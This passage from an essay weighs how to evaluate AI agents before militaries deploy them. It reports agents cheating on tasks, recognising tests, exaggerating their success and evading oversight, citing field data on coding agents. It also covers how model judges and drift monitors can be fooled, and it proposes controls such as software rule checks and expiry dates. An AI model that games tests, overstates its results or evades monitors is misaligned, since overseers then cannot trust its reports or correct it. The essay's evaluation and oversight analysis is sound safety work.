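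Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat on more serious work. That seems reasonable for a model that cheats in most runs. But if a model rarely cheats on office chores, that doesn't show it won't cheat under the pressure of a difficult military task.

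Evidence from real use avoids the problem of agents recognizing that they are being tested. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions of people using agents to write software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent exaggerating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. The rate of exaggeration may be higher or lower in staff work, but if it were the same, a headquarters running 1,000 sessions a day would receive about 20 seriously misleading reports of success a day.

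### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that published test methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, and they propose ten:

- **Specification.** The agent works within a bounded mission. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
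- **Stability.** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can find its cause and judge whether the change was justified. Corrections reach every part of the agent's memory that matters, in time for the mission.
- **Combination.** Testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its members. They can observe the messages between agents. They can trace a failure to its origin. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team.

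The list has no claims about supervision. The researchers call this the largest gap but leave it for later work, because it requires experiments with people.

Suppose an army wants an agent that proposes routes for supply trucks. Five kinds of evidence could support a decision to use it, though they differ in maturity:

| Evidence | Supply agent | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded mission | It plans routes for one brigade, using four listed data sources | Familiar from driverless cars, untested for military command |
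| A judgement of the whole path | Reviewers check its sources and every step, as well as the final route | Useful for finding faults, too unreliable for certification when a model is the judge |
| Constraints in software | Ordinary code blocks any route through a marked minefield | Good for exact rules, weak for general aims |
| Measured variation | Testers repeat the same planning task several hundred times | Feasible now, but nobody has validated the thresholds for later alarms |
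| An expiry date and an owner | Approval ends on 1 March unless a named colonel renews it | Common in other industries, with no agreed triggers for agents |

Engineers can describe a driverless car's operating domain by listing roads, speeds and weather. A military domain is harder to bound because an enemy will try to create conditions that aren't on the list. The supply agent's boundary is therefore most useful where software can enforce it, for instance by blocking connections to any data source beyond the four it is allowed to use, though software can't prevent the enemy from planting false reports in those four.

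Judging the whole path catches agents that reach a good answer in an unacceptable way, such as by reading files without permission. But people can't read thousands of long records, so testers often use a second model as the judge. The review reports that no judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning could change a judge's verdict. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. A model judge can help choose which records people should read, but testers must validate it before they rely on its verdicts.

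Constraints in software seem the most dependable of the five. The checking code sits between the model and its tools, so engineers can test it by conventional means whatever the model does. But someone has to state each rule exactly. "No routes through marked minefields" is easy to program, while "don't leave the main attack short of fuel" requires forecasting how the battle will go. The minefield rule also depends on an accurate map.

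Measuring how much an agent's results vary takes time more than new technology. Testers fix the model version, the tools and the starting memory, then repeat the task. With about 400 runs, they can estimate a success rate near 90% to within three percentage points. Once the agent is in use, a monitor can compare its behaviour with this baseline, but if the baseline is continually updated, the monitor may miss a slow decline. The review suggests keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested, running it on a sample of live inputs, and comparing its answers with those of the agent in use.

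An expiry date is important because an agent can change without an update. For the supply agent, approval should also end when the model, tools or data sources change, or when officers start rejecting many more routes than they did in testing. Medical-device regulation offers a useful precedent because it lets makers get a limited range of later changes approved in advance. For agents, the review names the choice of triggers as one of the main unresolved problems, since nobody has established how much change should end an approval. An expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, but it at least forces the owner to reassess the agent. The owner also needs the authority to switch the agent off, or the army may keep using it after the evidence is out of date.

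### Whether to field agents now

The argument for waiting is that nobody should rely on an agent in war when public test methods can't support a broad claim about it. This argument is strongest for targeting, where the agent may face conditions that testers never tried and its supervisor may have only seconds to notice an error.

Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers to adoption but argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI hasn't kept up. In May 2026 the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. The 30-day deployment rule makes the shortage worse, because each company's new models need their own tests. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, though current models may do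 much better. Their more lasting point is that operators stop using systems that fail in ways nobody has explained, so rushed testing could slow adoption.

Supporters of faster fielding reply that waiting also leads to deaths. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, called access to frontier AI "long overdue" and a necessity. If staff take six hours to notice an approaching enemy column that an agent would notice in five minutes, the delay endangers the troops in the column's path. Waiting would also leave some questions unanswered, because no laboratory test can show how an agent will behave after accumulating six months of memory in a real headquarters.

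The argument from delay depends on the agents' options being good as well as fast. Speed is easy to measure, but the public evidence on Agent Network doesn't show whether its options are better than those of a human staff. The Pentagon could find out by running the agents alongside existing staff for several months, with nobody acting on the agents' output. Independent officers would compare the two sets of options without knowing which came from the agents. This trial would postpone some of the benefits, and it wouldn't show how commanders behave once they depend on the system. But it would test the agents on real events as their memories grow, without the risk that a bad option does harm.
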